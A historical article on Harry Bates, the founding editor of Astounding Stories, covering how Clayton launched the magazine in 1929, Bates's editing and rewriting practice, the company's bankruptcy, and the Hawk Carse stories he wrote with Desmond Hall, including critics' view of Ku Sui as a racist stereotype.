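# Harry Bates: founding editor of Astounding Stories and science fiction writer

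## How Bates came to found Astounding Stories, 1900–1929

Hiram Gilmore Bates III (1900–1981), who worked as Harry Bates, was an American magazine editor and science fiction writer. In 1929 he persuaded the New York publisher William Clayton to start *Astounding Stories of Super-Science*. He edited it from the first issue, dated January 1930, until Clayton's business failed in 1933. The magazine has since changed owners and titles several times and is now called *Analog Science Fiction and Fact*. Bates is less well known than his story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), which became the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

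Most of the evidence about how the magazine began comes from Bates. He told the story in an essay, "To Begin", one of three pieces by the magazine's editors at the front of Alva Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964). The book is a fond history by a reader who had discovered *Astounding* at eleven.

### Pulp magazines and the Clayton chain

Pulp magazines were cheap fiction magazines printed on rough wood-pulp paper. *Argosy* set the pattern in 1896, when it began publishing only fiction and switched to the cheaper paper. In 1915 publishers began devoting whole magazines to a single type of story, starting with detective fiction, and by the late 1920s a large newsstand carried western, crime, flying, war and romance pulps.

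According to Pulp Artists' *W. M. Clayton*, William Mann Clayton (1884–1946) was born in London, the illegitimate son of Colonel William D'Alton Mann, who published a notorious New York gossip sheet. Clayton started as a travelling sales representative for Mann's magazines in 1905, and two years later he was managing the circulation of one of them, *Smart Set*. In the 1920s he built up his own line of pulps, including *Ranch Romances*, *Ace-High* and *Clues*.

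Clayton (1930) explained the chain to would-be contributors in *Wm Clayton and his magazines*, a few months after *Astounding* first appeared. Most of his editors looked after two or more magazines, and each magazine had a formula. Stories for *Ranch Romances* needed physical action, a cattle-country setting and a heroine with a vigorous but "not too rough" part to play. *Clues* accepted almost any crime story without supernatural or pseudo-scientific elements. Serials for *Ace-High* had to have six instalments, shrinking from 18,000 words to 4,000. An editor in this system was mainly a buyer, who had to find enough stories of the right kind and length to fill every issue.

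Clayton could ask for so much because he paid well. He promised writers a decision within two weeks and at least two cents a word, paid when the editor accepted the story. An 8,000-word story therefore earned at least $160. Many other pulps paid only when the story appeared in print. Bates recalled that this could take months or even years, and that some writers got nothing unless they threatened to sue. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Astounding Science-Fiction* puts the rate at competing science fiction magazines at half a cent a word, on publication or later, which would have been $40 for the same story.

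### Gernsback's *Amazing Stories*

Before science fiction had its own magazines, stories we would now call science fiction ran in *Argosy* and similar general pulps, under labels such as "scientific romances" or "different stories". Hugo Gernsback, an inventor and publisher of hobby magazines, started the first magazine devoted to them, *Amazing Stories*. The first issue, dated April 1926, went on sale in March.

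*Amazing* was larger than the usual pulp and had trimmed rather than ragged edges. Rogers describes an issue as 96 pages of heavy stock, measuring 8½ by 11 inches and priced at twenty-five cents. Gernsback began with reprints of H. G. Wells, Jules Verne and others, then brought in new writers. He wanted the stories to teach science as well as entertain, and he called them "scientifiction", a contraction of "scientific fiction" that he had coined in 1925. The magazine reached a circulation of 100,000 in less than a year, and organised science fiction fandom began when its letter column put readers in touch with one another.

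Gernsback lost control of *Amazing* in early 1929 but within months launched *Science Wonder Stories*, dated June, and *Air Wonder Stories*, dated July. PulpFest's *Harry Bates, Pittsburgh's Own* describes *Amazing* as the only magazine publishing science fiction when Bates made his proposal, but by the autumn of 1929 there were three monthlies on sale. Bates may not have noticed the newer two, since *Amazing* is the only one he mentioned in his account of the founding.

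### Bates before *Astounding*

Bates grew up in Pittsburgh, where his family had a long-established clock business. According to PulpFest's *Pittsburgh's Harry Bates*, he repaired clocks there in his early teens and returned to the work after leaving college after two years. His first editing job, in 1922, was on *The Beach Comber*. By 1923 he was reporting for *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, and he later operated a camera at a silent film studio in Yonkers, New York. Some of these details may come from Bates himself, since PulpFest's listed sources include an interview that two young fans, Julius Schwartz and Mortimer Weisinger, conducted with him for *Science Fiction Digest* in February 1933. However, PulpFest also used an online biographical dictionary and does not match individual facts to sources.

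It is not clear exactly when Bates joined Clayton. He wrote that he arrived a few days after Harold Hersey, an editor who had helped build up the chain, left in the fall of 1927. PulpFest suggests that the February 1929 issue of *Adventure Trails* may be the first Clayton pulp Bates edited, which leaves more than a year unaccounted for. Nothing in his career yet suggested a move into science fiction. By 1929 he was in charge of Clayton's general adventure magazine, which soon became *Wide World Adventures* and took stories from what Clayton called the "far-flung frontiers of the world".

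### The cover sheet and *Torchlights of History*

By Bates's account, *Astounding* owed its existence to blank space on a sheet of magazine covers. Each month Clayton's editors bought paintings for their covers, an engraver made plates from them, and the printer proofed all the covers together on one large glossy sheet. The editors initialled their own covers, and then the sheet, or another like it, went up on the wall of Clayton's office. The sheet had room for sixteen covers, in four rows of four. Bates thought Clayton had thirteen magazines, which left three spaces empty.

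Those three places made another magazine unusually cheap to produce. The firm was already paying for the paper that would carry the extra cover, and the additional press time would cost very little. Even a title that only reached the usual break-even point would add to Clayton's profits, because it would take over a share of the overhead already charged to the other magazines. Clayton also wouldn't have to pay another editor for a while, since the new magazine could go to Bates, "who would merely work double".

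Bates inferred Clayton's thinking from the sheet on the wall and did not report that Clayton ever told him any of this. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* and other later accounts present the inference as fact. It is plausible, and Clayton's 1930 article fits the arithmetic rather well. Clayton claimed fourteen titles and described thirteen, including *Astounding* and *Forest and Stream*, a hunting and fishing magazine. Without those two, and allowing for three pulps that came out about twice a month and two that came out every other month, the list needs roughly thirteen covers a month. The line-up could have been different the previous autumn, but Bates's figure was not far off.

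The founding itself took two conversations. Bates dated it to the weeks just before the stock market crash of October 1929. Clayton called him in, and he found the company's controller, its chief financial officer, already in the room. Clayton explained pleasantly that the controller had an idea for a magazine of period adventure, stories set in the past, and had even thought of a title: *Torchlights of History*. (Later summaries, among them The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bates, Harry*, attribute the suggestion to Clayton alone.)

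Bates argued against the proposed magazine at once, mainly because its editor would find it next to impossible to get enough good stories, or even passable ones. He talked as if the editor would be somebody else, though he had little doubt it would be him. Clayton told him to think it over for an hour or so. Bates then objected to the title, and Clayton invited him to find a better one. Bates left dismayed and a little angry, understanding that Clayton would start another magazine whatever he said and that only the kind of magazine was still undecided.

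Pulp editors often studied newsstand displays, partly in the hope of spotting a type of magazine that nobody was selling yet. At his desk, Bates remembered *Amazing*, whose covers showed preposterous machinery, coloured rays and monsters. He had once bought a copy and disliked it intensely; in 1964 he described it as "packed with puerilities". Now he wondered whether a well-written magazine on the same subjects might attract readers, and he persuaded himself that suitable stories would not be too hard to find. He bought the current issue, studied each story, listed possible titles and prepared his arguments. The next morning he went in expecting resistance, but Clayton agreed almost immediately.

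Bates was not a science fiction enthusiast. He proposed a science fiction magazine to get out of editing a historical one, and later admitted that he had misjudged the problem he was trying to avoid, because the kind of science fiction stories he wanted were even scarcer than historical ones. The admission makes his account more credible, since a man inventing a flattering story would probably have given himself a better motive.

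### The choice of a title

Bates had thought of about a dozen names and ranked them. His favourite was *Tomorrow*, but he never showed it to Clayton because it seemed too mild, too indefinite and "sort of highbrow". His second choice was *Science Fiction*. He liked its dignity but rejected it because hardly anyone had seen or heard the phrase, and those who saw it on a cover would expect sober stories about the science of the day. Readers would have learned what it meant in time, but the magazine might have failed before then.

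Rogers's chronology supports him on the first point. The earliest use of "science fiction" Rogers could find in a magazine was in the first issue of *Science Wonder Stories*, only a few months earlier, and *Amazing* still used "scientifiction". By Rogers's reckoning, no professional magazine put the words in its title for almost nine more years, until *Astounding* became *Astounding Science-Fiction* in March 1938.

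Bates argued for *Astounding*, his third choice of name. He thought it undignified but "gutsy", and its resemblance to *Amazing* was deliberate. He wanted that magazine's readers to notice it and everyone else to expect stories that would stun them. He preferred it to *Fantastic*, *Astonishing* and *Future*, also on the list.

Bates was less sure when he and Clayton settled on the rest of the title, "of Super-Science", and thought it might not have been that morning. He remembered that they chose it because it contained the word "science" and "super" promised something extra. He explained the phrase as "above and more than science", meaning inventions and discoveries beyond anything known, used to drive an adventure. In 1964 he defended it as a more honest label than "science fiction". He argued that a writer with a solid grounding in the sciences and a strict conscience would hardly be able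 to finish a science fiction story, and that nearly everything sold under that name was really fantasy.

In April 1930, Clayton asked writers for stories about "marvelous scientific devices yet to be actually invented" and gave accurate, convincing science the same weight as plot, action and suspense. Bates, however, wrote in 1964 as if accuracy had hardly mattered. Some of that frankness may be hindsight, although he maintained that he had been saying the same thing privately almost from the start.

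### The claims of Hersey and Dold

Two other men have been credited with the idea. About ten years before he wrote "To Begin", Bates was surprised to read in a fanzine, an amateur magazine by and for science fiction readers, that Hersey took the credit for himself. The fanzine may have been *Golden Atom*, whose 1954–55 issue printed the first part of an essay by Hersey, according to Author Wars' *Golden Atom, 1954-55*. The date fits, but Bates did not name the fanzine. About ten days before he wrote "To Begin", he read in Rogers's manuscript of a second claim, this one for Douglas Dold, another former Clayton editor. Bates thought Dold had made the claim himself, but in Rogers's book it comes from Dold's brother Elliott, an illustrator, who held that Douglas was mainly responsible for inspiring Clayton to start the magazine. Elliott's account is second-hand, and he had reason to favor his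 brother.

Bates answered with an extended joke about three sperms and one ovum, but he conceded that Hersey and Dold had seen the same newsstands he had, and that either of them might have suggested a science fiction magazine to Clayton before he did. He was certain only that nobody, including Dold and Clayton, had ever raised the idea with him, and that his proposal was the one that produced a magazine. He thought the name was so obvious that anyone would have come up with it.

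Hersey's claim, at least, is compatible with this. By his own description, he had "discussed plans with Clayton to launch a pseudo-science fantasy sheet", and nothing came of it. It is not unusual for a publisher to reject an idea and then accept it from someone else a year or two later, and an earlier conversation might explain why Clayton gave in so easily that morning. But the dates are hard to reconcile, because historians usually place Hersey's talk with Clayton in 1928, and by Bates's account Hersey had left by the fall of 1927.

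Rogers sided with Bates, reasoning that Bates was working at Clayton's firm while the magazine was taking shape, whereas Hersey and Dold were former Clayton editors with no active connection to it. The argument is good against Hersey but weaker against Dold, whom Rogers himself lists as the new magazine's consulting editor. Bates also remembered Dold dropping in often, pleased with the new magazine, and bringing in two or three friends as contributors, including the established pulp writer Murray Leinster. Someone that close to the office could have spoken to Clayton without Bates hearing of it.

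Rogers was not an independent judge either. He read his first issue in 1934, so he had no first-hand knowledge of events in 1929. He thanked Bates for "overwhelming assistance" with the book, and Bates read the manuscript before it went to press. The later accounts do not add a second witness. PulpFest cites "To Begin" for its account of the founding, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the same story in outline.

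That leaves one participant writing from memory some 35 years later. Bates's memory matches Clayton's 1930 article where the two can be compared, on the approximate size of the chain, the two-cent rate and Bates's double editorship. He also acknowledged some doubts, about the number of magazines and about when the full title took shape. But his word is the only evidence for what happened between the three men in Clayton's office. Clayton's article doesn't cover the origin of *Astounding*, and Clayton had been dead for years when Bates first read that Hersey claimed credit for the idea.

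## Editing Astounding Stories and Strange Tales, 1930–1933

### The policy and the first issue

The first *Astounding*, dated January 1930, went on sale in December 1929. It had 144 untrimmed pages and cost twenty cents, five cents less than *Amazing*. Hans Wessolowski, who worked as "Wesso", painted the cover, which showed a pilot fighting off a giant beetle. He painted the covers of all 34 Clayton issues.

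In the opening editorial of Astounding Stories (1930), signed "The Editor", Bates told readers that time was the only real difference between the astounding and the commonplace. He wrote that talking by wire over a thousand miles would have seemed astounding in 1840, and predicted that his readers' children or grandchildren would travel to the moon. He promised stories that would be "strictly accurate in their science" as well as thrilling. He wasn't especially careful about accuracy himself, since he listed a metal that resists gravity and floats in the air among the things that had become commonplace by 1930.

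Gernsback had written in much the same way for *Amazing*, whose slogan was "extravagant fiction today, cold fact tomorrow". *Astounding Histories, January 1930* (2020), an article on a website that now uses the Amazing Stories name, makes the comparison and adds that Bates avoided Gernsback's word "scientifiction". The site's *Astounding Histories, February 1930* notes that the February issue had no editorial and went straight to the advertisements.

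The requirements Clayton published for writers that April were more practical. He named invisibility, time machines, invasions of Earth, interplanetary adventure and the fourth dimension as suitable subjects. Each story needed a hero and heroine to sympathise with and a villain to dislike. He told writers not to explain so much of the science that the story suffered, and presented this as the difference between *Astounding* and the other "pseudo-scientific" magazines. Short stories could run to 10,000 words and novelettes to 35,000.

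Two months earlier, Gernsback's *How to Write "Science" Stories* (1930) had appeared in the same trade magazine, *Writer's Digest*. Gernsback was recruiting writers for his new *Scientific Detective Monthly*, though much of his advice applied to any science fiction. His one fixed rule was scientific accuracy. A story had to explain a scientific theme based on known principles, and he suggested showing the finished manuscript to a professor or a physics teacher. He complained that one author had made a man invisible with non-reflecting paint and explained the optics well enough, but had forgotten that the man would still cast a shadow.

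Yet Gernsback also told writers that plenty of science did not excuse them from having a plot, and that they should break up long descriptions with action. Gary Westfahl, the scholar who edited a reprint of the article, thinks it corrects some common misconceptions about Gernsback, who gave at least as much attention to effective fiction as to science. The two magazines' stated requirements were therefore fairly similar. But Gernsback wanted readers to learn something, so a character who twirled dials had to explain what they were for, while Clayton wanted convincing science that didn't interrupt the story.

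The gap is easier to see in the seven stories Bates printed in the first issue. In Victor Rousseau's serial "The Beetle Horde", two explorers fall through a hole at the South Pole into a hollow Earth, where a mad scientist is preparing to release trillions of man-sized beetles on the world above. The hero of Ray Cummings's "Phantoms of Reality" uses a battery belt to change his rate of vibration and reach a primitive shadow of New York, where he helps overthrow a decadent court. Murray Leinster's "Tanks", which Rogers counted among the best stories in any Clayton issue, follows two infantrymen through a tank war set in 1932.

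S. P. Meek's "The Cave of Horror" came closest to Gernsback's formula. Its scientist-detective, Dr. Bird, works out that the monster in Kentucky's Mammoth Cave is invisible because its colour is ultraviolet. He photographs it with a rock-crystal lens, which transmits ultraviolet light, then attacks it with explosives, cyanide gas and electric shocks.

None of this was strictly accurate, and the idea of a hollow Earth was plainly wrong. Rogers thought the magazine contained just enough science to support the action. Bates's blurbs were as sensational as the stories. One from February 1931 advertised "a Titanic Offensive of Justice on the Unspeakable Man-Things of Torg".

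### Buying and rewriting

Bates and Clayton agreed that *Astounding* could not survive without action and adventure. They could think of fewer than half a dozen competent pulp writers who had ever produced anything suitable, so Bates turned to writers from his adventure magazine. He recalled in his essay for Rogers that most of them knew almost nothing about science or technology, and that he had to put much of the science into their stories himself.

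Bates dictated long letters of instruction, often with a short lecture on a scientific point or an idea for rescuing the plot. The stories that came back were often what he called "cripples", and he rewrote them between the lines of the typescript, which he then sent to the printer. Sometimes he returned a manuscript for the writer to repair, but only when he dared, because his writers were professionals with a living to make, and each would accept only so much correction before going back to westerns or detective stories. At least one left after a rejection.

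For the same reason, Bates by his own admission regularly bought stories he did not want. He bought some to keep a writer who might improve and others to fill pages that would otherwise have been blank. He insisted that every editor did this. Because of these purchases, the magazine's contents are a poor guide to his taste.

Bates did not choose the stories alone. Clayton approved every purchase and, to Bates's surprise, became an enthusiast. He would come to Bates's office to collect the stories Bates had passed, and if Bates was out, he might take everything in sight, including stories Bates had not read or had already rejected. The readers who wrote in gave Bates little guidance because they loved everything. Some asked for stories like those in *Amazing*, and Bates eventually tried to get a couple that combined the two styles, but he could not make the mixture work. His own favourites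 were a humorous story, "An Extra Man", and a half-poetic one, "Out Around Rigel". He also tried writing for the magazine with Desmond Hall, who became his assistant.

Bates's great advantage was that he paid writers more than his competitors did. He paid two cents a word, or $200 for a 10,000-word story. The same story would have earned $50 at his competitors' half a cent a word, or $25 at the lowest rate Gernsback quoted. Bates paid Cummings and Leinster as much as four cents a word, which would have been $400 for a story of that length.

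The timing of payment also mattered. Clark Ashton Smith, a California writer of fantasy and horror, sold many stories to Gernsback's *Wonder Stories*. In a letter to Margaret St. Clair, partly reprinted in Deep Cuts' *Her Letters To Clark Ashton Smith* (2022), he complained that he had given Gernsback "some of my finest work" but hesitated to send more because the magazine paid so slowly. Smith eventually hired a lawyer to get his money, according to Black Gate's *A Jaunt Through Clark Ashton Smith's Collected Fantasies* (2017).

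### *Strange Tales*

In 1931 Clayton gave Bates two more magazines, *Strange Tales* and the history magazine that Bates had talked him out of in 1929. The history magazine appeared under what Bates called "a more suitable name", which he did not specify. The two magazines came out in alternate months, so together they filled one more place on the monthly cover sheet. Bates joked that this was the chief merit of *Strange Tales*.

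*Strange Tales* ran for seven issues, from September 1931 to January 1933, and cost twenty-five cents. Clayton meant it to compete with *Weird Tales*, the leading magazine of supernatural fiction. The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Strange Tales* describes the two as similar in policy, although Bates put more weight on action. Some of the stories he published were close to science fiction. The werewolves in Jack Williamson's "Wolves of Darkness" (January 1932), for example, are aliens from another dimension. Bates paid two cents a word here too, more than *Weird Tales*, and attracted several of its best-known writers, including Smith, Robert E. Howard and Henry S. Whitehead.

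Howard's experience was probably typical. Bates turned down "The Thing on the Roof" and "The Horror from the Mound", both of which *Weird Tales* later published. He accepted "The People of the Dark" only after asking for revisions and printed it in June 1932.

Smith did better, with five stories in seven issues. Bates also accepted his "The Seed from the Sepulcher", but the magazine closed before publishing it, and Smith had to cut 500 words to sell it to *Weird Tales*, according to Baen. Smith had also intended "The Demon of the Flower" for *Strange Tales*, but it appeared in *Astounding* in December 1933, under the next editor.

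H. P. Lovecraft sent Bates several stories in early 1931, but Bates bought none, apparently because they had too much atmosphere and too little action. In a letter, Lovecraft said instead that he stayed away because Bates could not promise him immunity from "the copy-slasher's shears and blue pencil". Lovecraft was not neutral, but he was writing at the time, more than thirty years before Bates described his own rewriting, and he had no interest in making Bates look hard-working. Lovecraft's only work in *Strange Tales* was his uncredited share of Whitehead's "The Trap".

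### "Triplanetary" and the last issues

*Astounding* stopped appearing monthly with the June 1932 issue, and Clayton then published it roughly every two months. Bates, meanwhile, had secured a novel from E. E. Smith, whom Rogers calls the most highly regarded writer in the field. *Amazing* had published all of Smith's earlier novels. Smith agreed to write "Triplanetary" for Bates partly because two cents a word was more than twice what *Amazing* paid, and partly because he was tired of *Amazing* rewriting his work. He may not have known that Bates also rewrote stories.

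In the *Harry Bates letter to Richard Dodson 1932-04-18*, Bates gave a correspondent in Missouri the subscription prices and confirmed that Smith's novel "Triplanetary" would appear in *Astounding*. According to Rogers, however, Clayton did not ask Bates to start paying on publication until a couple of months before the end, and Smith finished the novel after that change. If both dates are right, Bates was advertising a novel he did not yet have. The delay cost Smith his fee, because under the old rule he would have been paid on acceptance.

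Bates announced the serial in the January 1933 issue, with half of the novel to appear in the next issue. He also restored the magazine's full title, added a "Science Forum" under Carlyle Elliott, a Ph.D., and said he was asking his writers for more science, which he would check more rigorously than ever. Clayton had decided in October 1932 that January would be the last issue, and Bates's job ended with it, but nothing in these plans suggests that Bates expected the magazine to close.

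Clayton then called Bates back to edit one more issue. The firm had already paid for enough stories and illustrations to fill it, and Clayton calculated that he would lose less money by publishing them than by writing them off. Bates used Wesso's painting for "Triplanetary" on the March 1933 cover, as the supposed illustration for Williamson's "Salvage in Space". He did not explain the missing novel to readers. Clayton paid Smith nothing, and "Triplanetary" began running in January 1934 in *Amazing*, the magazine Smith had wanted to leave.

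Clayton went bankrupt in April 1933. T. R. Foley bought the magazine titles for $100 and resold them in August to Street & Smith, a long-established pulp publisher. Street & Smith brought *Astounding* back with an issue dated October 1933 but did not revive *Strange Tales*.

### Why Clayton failed

Accounts differ on whether *Astounding* made money. Bates said it never made a profit in any month, though it nearly broke even in most. He said *Amazing* and *Wonder Stories* were already surviving on the same small group of science fiction readers. Almost all of those readers seemed to buy *Astounding* too, but they could not support a magazine that paid writers two cents a word, and he never attracted quite enough readers from the other Clayton pulps. Some later histories call the magazine profitable, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls it "reasonably successful".

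Bates's version is better supported because, although he did not keep the books, he worked closely with the controller and had good reason to remember any profit. The disagreement may be partly about accounting. *Astounding* carried a share of Clayton's overhead, so it could have shown a small loss while still leaving the firm better off.

The bankruptcy also has two explanations. In Rogers's version, Clayton had bought out his partner, who had supplied most of the capital, and had to pay him immediately. To raise cash he could no longer get from the partner, Clayton published *Astounding* less often and delayed payments to writers. The controller showed one cheque, made out to the partner for a quarter of a million dollars, around the editorial offices as a curiosity. Rogers had heard that the firm finally failed for lack of $25,000.

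In the other version, Clayton tried to protect himself by buying the company that printed his magazines, but could not complete the payments. Publishers normally paid their printers three months in arrears, but when credit tightened in May 1931, printers wanted their money sooner, and some took over magazines that owed them money.

The partner story is closer to a first-hand account. Rogers does not name his source, but the detail about the cheque must come from someone in the office, and Bates read the manuscript. In his essay Bates refused to explain the bankruptcy, saying only that the circumstances "were not what you would think". The printer story has more precise dates and better explains the timing, and Clayton may have attempted both purchases. In either case he had taken on a debt much larger than any loss *Astounding* could have made.

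### Judgments of Bates as editor

Jack Williamson, who sold stories to both magazines, called Bates "professional" in *The Early Williamson* (1975). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes his recollection that Bates asked for tightly built adventures with capable heroes who won in the end. Bates also expected lively, halfway believable super-science, but "it couldn't take much space". Williamson's account matches the requirements Clayton printed in 1930.

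Critics have been harder on the results. The encyclopedia's entry on the magazine, which the historian Mike Ashley co-wrote, says the vast majority of the Clayton stories are deservedly forgotten. It says Bates's *Astounding* brought the pulp formula into science fiction and "juvenilized the field", and it quotes the critic R. Jere Black's summary of the typical plot, "hero vs alien". Even Rogers, who loved the magazine, thought most of the stories deserved to be forgotten. He made exceptions for Leinster and for Cummings's novels, which he found naive but enjoyable.

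One of Bates's two defences was that almost all science fiction is fantasy, so nobody had grounds to look down on super-science. He granted that later stories were often better written and more thought-provoking, but denied that they were any less impossible. This is a fair reply to complaints about accuracy, but not to the complaint that the plots were all alike. It was also an awkward argument for Bates to make, because he had promised strict accuracy in his first issue.

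Bates also cited the market in his defence. He said he welcomed stories with "more refined or scientific values" and always made sure that Clayton approved the rare good one, but that large numbers of his readers would have disliked the kind of story *Amazing* ran. His successor, F. Orlin Tremaine, another former Clayton editor, gave this claim a rough test. Tremaine began uncertainly, with only three science fiction stories among the eleven in his first issue, but in December 1933 he announced that every issue would include a "thought variant", a story built on an idea that other writers had neglected.

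The first was Nat Schachner's "Ancestral Voices", in which a time traveller kills a Hun in 452 who turns out to be his ancestor. The traveller vanishes, along with fifty thousand other descendants of all races. Schachner was attacking the Nazi doctrine of Nordic superiority, a subject unlike anything in the Clayton issues. Rogers admitted that under Tremaine's policy the ideas were not always new and writers began to neglect character. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that the policy may have been more of a publicity gimmick than a coherent plan. Still, *Astounding* was the leading science fiction magazine by the end of 1934, with an estimated circulation of 50,000, about twice that of either rival.

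So there were readers for something more ambitious than Bates had usually printed. But Tremaine also had Street & Smith's excellent distribution, and he paid about one cent a word, half Bates's rate. If *Astounding* really had nearly broken even at two cents, that saving alone could have made it profitable. Tremaine also had writers experienced in science fiction, whom Bates had lacked in 1930. Williamson and Leinster, who wrote thought variants for Tremaine, had been regulars under Bates, and Schachner had sold Bates "Pirates of the Gorm".

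## Hawk Carse and the stories written with Desmond Hall, 1931–1952

### Writing for his own magazine

In *Astounding*'s first months, Bates sometimes thought it would be easier to write all the stories himself than to keep repairing other people's. After about a year, he and a young writer named Desmond Hall wrote a story with the ingredients he had been asking for and signed it with an invented name. In his essay for Rogers, Bates recalled that Clayton was quite pleased. The controller who had wanted *Torchlights of History* read the story without being asked, which Bates called "a phenomenon", and came to Bates's office to praise it. Readers liked it too, so Bates and Hall wrote more.

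Bates hid his part in these stories from Clayton, who never found out. Bates said he wanted to avoid any prejudice for or against them. He did tell the controller about the first one, and the controller approved "the irregularity" and encouraged him to continue. The irregularity was that Bates, as editor, was recommending that Clayton buy stories Bates had helped write. At two cents a word, a 20,000-word novelette cost Clayton $400. Bates did not say whether he took a share. Clayton still read each story and could turn it down. Not knowing who wrote it perhaps made him a fairer judge, but it also meant he couldn't allow for Bates's own interest in the story.

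Bates said that he created the characters and plot for the Hawk Carse stories and that Hall "as usual" wrote the basic draft, so they had presumably worked the same way before.

Desmond Winter Hall (1911–1992) was born in Sydney and moved to the United States as a young man. He was nineteen when the first joint story, "The Tentacles from Below", appeared in February 1931. It is unclear how long he was Bates's assistant editor. The SF Encyclopedia's *Hall, Desmond W* gives 1930–1933. Rogers puts him on the staff of the first issue but elsewhere says he was Bates's assistant for about nine months. Bates wrote that Hall became his assistant after their first collaboration, which rules out his being on the first issue's staff and fits the nine months better.

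Hall stayed for about a year under Tremaine and then became editor of the magazine *Mademoiselle*. The writer H. L. Gold later claimed that Hall, not Tremaine, had really run *Astounding* in that period, but the SF Encyclopedia expresses some doubt about this.

### The pen names

Bates and Hall wrote twelve known stories together between 1931 and 1933. They used two joint pen names, and one further collaboration appeared under Hall's name alone.

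| Name on the story | Written by | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Gilmore | Bates and Hall | The four original Hawk Carse stories; "The Tentacles from Below" and "Four Miles Within" (1931); "The Coffin Ship" (1933) |
| H. G. Winter | Bates and Hall | "The Hands of Aten" and "The Midget from the Island" (1931); "Seed of the Arctic Ice" (1932); "Under Arctic Ice" (1933) |
| D. W. Hall | Bates and Hall | "A Scientist Rises" (1932) |
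| A. R. Holmes | Bates | "The Slave Ship from Space" (1931) |

Bates and Hall drew on their own names for their joint pseudonyms. Gilmore was Bates's middle name, and "H. G. Winter" combined Bates's first two initials with Hall's middle name. Hall also wrote stories alone, including "Werewolves of War", which ran in the same issue as "The Tentacles from Below", and two more as Ainslee Jenkins.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Bates used the name Holmes about ten times but identifies only one of the stories, "The Slave Ship from Space", in which aliens abduct humans. The others may have appeared in other kinds of pulp magazine. The writer Avram Davidson imitated "The Slave Ship from Space" when he was twelve and later judged his version "fully as bad as the original".

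Bates may also have published a story before *Astounding* existed. "The City of Eric", about a lost race, appeared in *Amazing Stories Quarterly* in spring 1929, signed "Quien Sabe", Spanish for "who knows". According to the encyclopedia, Bates is generally thought to be the author, but the historian E. F. Bleiler credits Numa C. Hero. Bates's own account favours Bleiler's view. He remembered *Amazing* in autumn 1929 as a magazine he had once bought and hated, which would be odd if its publisher had printed his story a few months earlier.

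### "Hawk Carse"

After nearly two years Bates still thought his writers could not combine convincing characters with the magazine's "not-too-convincing science". He decided to show them how with a new story, which would give them a vivid hero and villain to copy and give readers what he called "a whopping hero versus villain".

Gilmore's *Hawk Carse* (1931) is set on the frontier of the solar system in the twenty-second century, before patrol ships have brought Earth's law there. Carse, a trader and adventurer, has a ranch on Iapetus, a moon of Saturn, where he keeps ninety phantis, savage ostrich-like animals with valuable horns. He is on his way to collect the half-year's harvest of horn when a radio call reports a pirate attack. He dives at the pirates' ship and fires, but its defences hold. The pirates fly away without the horn, and Carse finds his six men dead. He has Friday, his Black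 companion, dig two graves, one for the men and one that he says he will need later.

Carse loads the horn and gives chase. Over the radio, the pirate leader, Judd the Kite, taunts him about an injury that five men once inflicted on him, and counts to five. A yellow fungus that the pirates had planted in the cargo then pours out and kills Carse's crew of four. Carse and Friday survive in their space-suits. They can't remove the fungus, so they hide and wait for Judd to board and clear it with gas. Carse then surprises the pirates and tells Judd to count to five again, as the signal for a gunfight. He shoots one man who draws early, but a prisoner he had tied up below deck gets free and knocks out Carse and Friday from behind.

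Judd takes them back to Iapetus, where his men get drunk. Friday bites through the ropes on Carse's wrists. The pirates then drag Friday outside, stand him against the animals' fence and burn him slowly with a ray-gun. Carse climbs onto the ranch house roof and cuts the fence with five shots, and the herd stampedes over the pirates. Friday escapes into the empty grave. Carse corners Judd and four others in the attic, makes Judd count to five for the last time, and kills them all.

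The story could easily become a western again, with cattle in place of the phantis and revolvers in place of the ray-guns. Bleiler called the series "traditional pulp Western stories transplanted into space", in a passage reprinted in *The History of Space Hawk*, a web page for *Space Vulture*, a later novel inspired by the series. He thought Carse outdid the cowboys he was based on, since Carse lets his enemies draw first and then shoots them through the forehead, even when outnumbered four or five to one. The western pattern suited Bates's purpose because his adventure writers could already write that kind of plot.

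They could also have learned something from the construction. The spare grave, the count to five and Carse's refusal to kill prisoners all come up early and matter later. Nobody explains how the ray-guns or gravity plates work, so the science never slows the action.

The story is much weaker as an example of convincing character. Carse whispers, stares coldly and strokes the fringe of hair that hides his forehead, and his left eyelid twitches when he is very angry. These habits make him easy to recognise, but he does not change during the story, and Judd has no trait except cruelty.

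Bates deliberately wrote an open ending, "calculated to make the readers cry for a second, and third". Judd's real master, the scientist Ku Sui, never appears in the story, but Carse learns that Judd was due to meet Ku Sui in seven days. In the last scene, Carse sets out to keep the appointment. Readers also don't learn what is under the hair or who all of the five men were.

The plan worked on Clayton. It seemed to Bates that Clayton had barely taken the manuscript away before he was back with a huge "Yes!" circled on the envelope. Bates had never seen him so openly pleased, and Clayton ordered more stories like it.

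### The sequels

The second story, Gilmore's *The Affair of the Brains* (1932), begins with Carse waiting at the meeting place in Judd's ship. He watches his screens for an approaching vessel but sees none, and then Ku Sui speaks from behind him. According to the blogger Michael R. Brown in *Hawk Carse*, this is possible because Ku Sui's base is an asteroid he can move and make invisible. Ku Sui has removed the brains of five leading scientists from Earth and linked them together to draw on their combined knowledge. He has also framed Carse's friend Eliot Leithgow for their deaths, and now wants Leithgow's brain as well.

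That plot runs through the next two stories, "The Bluff of the Hawk" and "The Passing of Ku Sui", which *Astounding* printed in May and November 1932. Carse eventually frees the brains, which receive new bodies, and clears Leithgow's name. The page references in AustLit, a database of Australian literature, add up to 160 pages for the four stories, more than an issue of *Astounding*. Brown thinks they read more like a serialised novel than a set of short stories.

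Bates wrote the fifth, "The Return of Hawk Carse", without Hall. It appeared in *Amazing* in July 1942 but is set only three months after the fourth. The five scientists and their wives are unhappy with the new bodies, so Leithgow finds a way to recreate the old ones from sound recordings. Ku Sui turns out to be alive and planning another version of his linked brains. Rogers wrote that by then "the magic had worn thin".

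The stories never fully answer the questions Bates raised in the ending to bring readers back. Brown found that Ku Sui and a Venusian named Lars Tantril were among the five men, but the stories never identify the last two or explain what Carse's hair conceals.

### Ku Sui and Friday

Ku Sui is a racist stereotype. Rogers, Bleiler and the critic G. W. Thomas, in *Link*, all trace him to Fu Manchu, the Chinese criminal genius of Sax Rohmer's novels. Thomas adds that the series inherited Rohmer's racial elements along with his characters. The SF Encyclopedia's *Gilmore, Anthony* describes Carse's mission as driving the "Yellow Peril" from space, using the old name for the fear that Asians threatened the white world.

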